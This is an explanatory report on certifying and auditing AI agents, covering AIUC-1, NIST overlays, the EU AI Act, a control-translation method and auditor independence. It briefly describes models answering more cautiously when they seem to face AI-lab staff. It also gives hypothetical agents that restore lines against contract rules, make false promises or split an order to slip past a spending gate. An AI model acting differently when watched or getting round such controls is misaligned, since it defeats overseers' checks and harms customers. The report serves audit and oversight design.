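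AIUC-1 combines a review of controls, as in SOC 2, with attacks on the product, as in Common Criteria. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) describes quarterly red-teaming and annual reviews of operational, legal and technical controls. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm that performs these audits, the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before certification. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the framework has more than 50 controls in six areas. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the applicant decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. A telephone company could have only its billing-enquiries agent certified and then advertise the badge beside an uncertified agent that restores lines.

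The quarterly tests leave shorter gaps than an annual audit, but an agent whose model changes the day after a test can still run for three months on a version that AIUC has not tested. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a control meant to narrow this gap. Before the company deploys a system change that requires formal review, it must test the change. An update that a supplier makes without telling the company would never reach that review. The certificate also reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the results of the latest quarterly test.

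NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports industry-led standards, works on open protocols through which agents communicate, and researches agents' identity and security. Nobody can yet be certified against this work. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that such work is not binding but often influences what government buyers and financial supervisors expect.

The second NIST project could fit more directly into federal authorization. A control overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to a type of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that overlay writers can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, the catalogue requires an organisation to monitor its controls but lets it choose how often, and an overlay for agents could set the interval. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for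 Super Intelligence Systems* still lists the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposals. The most advanced overlay, for AI that makes predictions, had reached an annotated outline in January 2026. NIST renamed the project in October without changing its scope.

The Australian Government describes what to test in more detail. Its addendum to the national AI technical standard requires agencies to evaluate their agents continuously. They must check that an agent stays within its constraints and access rights, chooses the right tool, and passes it accurate parameters. They must also evaluate how well the agent manages its memory, including how accurately and quickly it retrieves information. A telephone agent that had learned from customers' ratings to restore expired lines could do well on the memory tests by storing and retrieving that lesson correctly. Agencies therefore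 also have to test how the agent uses its memories, which the requirement on constraints covers.

The EU AI Act places the main duty on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and must report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days. The organisation using the system must monitor it, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell the provider about risks. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. For most high-risk systems outside regulated products, the provider does this assessment itself.

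These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. An agent that only restores telephone lines would probably fall outside the high-risk category. If the company also let it decide which customers are creditworthy enough to buy a phone in instalments, the duties would probably apply.

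### Turning a standard's requirements into controls

A standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 sets goals that someone must then turn into software, procedures or records. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, April 2026) proposes a method for deciding which of these each goal belongs in. It addresses the danger that a company can satisfy a governance framework without meaningful controls on what its agent does.

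The first step is to take one goal and the second is to rewrite it as a control with seven parts:

κ = ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, φ, δ, ε, *o*⟩

Under the contract rule, the telephone agent (*a*) may make a restore call (*x*) on a customer's line (*r*) only if the contract has not ended (φ). The gate allows or refuses the call (δ) and writes a log entry (ε). The head of billing (*o*) is accountable for the rule.

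Next, the company judges whether software can enforce the control during a run. The control is a good candidate if the harm must be prevented, software can observe the necessary facts before the action, and the rule needs little human judgement. It is an even better candidate if mistakes are hard to undo and the log can clearly record what happened. In the fourth step, the company assigns the control to one or more layers, and in the last it names the control's evidence and owner.

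Koch illustrates the result with an agent that buys supplies for a company:

| Requirement | Main form of the control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive orders | Runtime rule: software checks the vendor's identifier before creating an order | Signed record of the lookup, the decision and the order |
| The agent uses only the systems it needs | Design constraint: engineers issue narrow credentials | List of permissions, and a log of refused actions |
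| Purchases above €5,000 need approval | Human escalation: the order waits for a person | Approval with the person's identity and the time |
| Every change can be traced and replayed | Evidence duty: the company records each run and keeps the records for review | Complete trace, including tool calls and results |

A fifth requirement is that the ranking of suppliers stay fair, explainable and open to challenge. This is too open-ended to check before each action, so Koch assigns it to careful design, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

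The spending rule shows how translation can lose some of a rule's meaning. If the agent needed €9,000 of equipment, it could place two orders of €4,500, and a gate that checked each order separately would allow both. Koch recommends testing whether a translated control preserves the meaning of the goal and whether it can account for earlier steps. Either test should expose the split order.

The method would also make an audit easier, because the auditor could ask the named owner for the named evidence. But Koch worked from public summaries of the ISO standards, not their individual clauses, and has not tried the method on a working deployment. It is therefore unknown whether two engineers would sort the same standard's requirements the same way.

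### The White House Accord

The largest AI developers have now promised to submit to outside audit. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that companies developing frontier models should establish:

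- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent them from entering technical systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether somebody fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

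Listed companies divide responsibility for their accounts in much the same way.

The Accord had no dates until early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the timetable that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company will form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene the board committee.

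Under this timetable, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards for the auditor to apply. The company also writes those standards itself, so an auditor could truthfully report that the company meets all of them even if they are weak. The timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms the same way. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

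The telephone company is outside the Accord because it rents its model. It could still benefit if its supplier shared the auditor's findings, such as whether the model tends to work around restrictions. But most of the company's safety argument depends on its own gate, tools and records, which the audit would not cover.

An industry body might eventually set common rules. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea, modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

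### Access and competence

An auditor who receives only the documents a company chooses to hand over will mostly learn what the company already knows. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. They would see roughly what the company's internal risk staff see, and would be free to publish what they found. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko put the idea to several specialists. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, replied that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. For example, a database engineer would mention the telephone company's overnight update within minutes, but an auditor might never find it in the policy files.

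Auditors who work alongside the staff and share a social life with them may find it hard to criticise them, and Lilian Edwards, a professor of law, expects "cultural capture". Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could also remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from the published findings, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Edwards expects commercial and political interests to influence what the company removes. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. A third party with access to the full report could review each deletion and publish the number of deletions and the reasons for them, which would protect real secrets and make it harder to hide embarrassing findings among them.

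The model may also treat an auditor differently from a customer. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but models gave supposed employees of AI laboratories more cautious answers, with longer and more critical reasoning. Older models sometimes wrote that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Chiodo therefore wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not expect an audit. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random sampling does not help auditors anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, and an auditor with enough time could examine a sample of ordinary traces and run planned attacks from accounts that look like customers'.

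Few people can do all this work. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not understand. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand models and attacks, from assurance professionals, who know how to assess controls and evidence. An accountant might confirm that the telephone company reviews every alarm but not notice that its monitor cannot detect false promises. A red-teamer might find the false promises but not ask whether the company has revoked former employees' access.

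### Independence and the sale of insurance

The Accord calls for independent assessment but, as Desai points out, does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then report favourably on them, or agree to a scope that excludes the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would gain from rules that kept out less qualified competitors, but that interest does not invalidate the argument. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by an auditor, adds that rules would protect careful auditors from cheaper rivals who do less.

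Financial auditing had the same problem, and the US Congress responded with two measures that the Accord lacks. The energy company Enron had paid its auditor large consulting fees before it collapsed in 2001. Congress then barred auditors of listed companies from selling many other services to the same clients, and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

AIUC has more roles than an ordinary auditor. It writes the AIUC-1 framework, accredits the auditors, tests the agents by attacking them, issues the certificates, and sells the insurance that certification makes available. According to a guide published by the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team also carries out an applicant's initial assessment and then helps to fix the gaps, which usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC may therefore test safeguards that it recommended. Outside firms examine the evidence on controls. BSI does this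 through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* service, and Schellman was the first firm to receive accreditation. But the applicant chooses the auditor, and a firm that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies, whose ratings were inflated before the 2008 financial crisis partly because the rated companies paid for them. AIUC's founders reply that an insurer loses money when a certified agent fails. This gives the insurer a reason to certify carefully, but the policy's payout limit caps its loss. Suppose AIUC earned $60,000 a year from an agent in fees and premiums, and the policy paid out at most $1 million. Ignoring other costs, AIUC would make money on average as long as the chance of a full claim stayed below 6% a year. The agent's customers might consider 6% far too high, especially if a failure could cost them $10 million.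 An insurer also has no financial reason to look for harms that its policies exclude.

An auditor that also sells insurance learns about failures through claims and can respond by raising the price or changing the tests, an advantage over an ordinary auditor, which may never hear about a failure after signing the report. The conflict of interest would be smaller if a separate body accredited the auditors and a tester with no stake in the sale carried out some of the attacks.

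### Whether certified organisations are safer

The main argument for certification is that it makes a company do useful work that it might otherwise postpone, such as naming owners, limiting permissions and keeping logs. One audit can also serve hundreds of buyers who could not each send their own experts. The main objection is that companies learn to produce the documents that auditors want. According to Zeltser, documents alone can satisfy some requirements in AIUC-1's safety and society areas. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) quotes Gunter Ollmann, an executive at a company that sells security testing, as saying that "standards alone will not prevent abuse".

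In September 2013, an assessor certified that the American retailer Target complied with the payment card industry's security standard. Within about three months, attackers had stolen some 40 million card numbers. Target's security software raised alarms during the attack, but staff did not act on them in time. The case shows that a certified company can fail badly, but it does not show whether certified companies fail less often than others.

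Comparisons across many organisations have had mixed results. The British government reports 92% fewer insurance claims from organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its scheme for basic protections such as prompt updates and secure settings. However, organisations that choose to adopt the controls may already have been more careful.

In a 2018 study of American hospitals, Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson tried to allow for such differences. Some of the hospitals had attested that they met federal standards for electronic records, including a security requirement. Those hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but the improvement did not continue the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and fell later. In 2017, Corey Angst and colleagues found that hospitals that adopted security technology mainly for appearance's sake gained less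 protection from it than those that made it part of their work. Both studies concern hospitals' data, not agents, but they suggest that the effects of a requirement can depend heavily on how an organisation carries it out.

A certificate with lax requirements can even be a bad sign. Benjamin Edelman reported in 2011 that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer at the time, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. A competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements had some positive value.

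Suppose, for example, that 80% of agents on the market are sound. A careful auditor passes 95% of the sound agents and 20% of the unsound ones, so if every supplier applies, 95% of certified agents are sound. A lax auditor passes all the sound agents and 90% of the unsound ones, so only 82% of certified agents are sound, barely more than in the market as a whole. If suppliers of sound agents then see little point in certification and only half of them apply, the share falls to 69%, and a buyer would be more likely to get a sound agent by picking at random from the whole market than by choosing a certified one.

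There is little direct evidence on whether ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 reduce breaches. Many breaches never become public, certified companies tend to be larger than others, and a company with better monitoring may report more breaches because it notices more of them. A fair comparison would have to match companies by size and industry and count only the breaches that outsiders discovered.

The evidence does not exist yet for agents, since AIUC-1 dates only from 2025. The AICPA and AIUC have since announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, and KPMG expects forthcoming changes to the SOC 2 criteria to cover AI. More agents will therefore probably be audited soon. AIUC's insurance claims could show whether its tests predict real losses. If AIUC insures only certified agents, it cannot compare them with uncertified ones, but it could publish whether agents that did badly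 in a quarterly test later caused more claims than those that did well.
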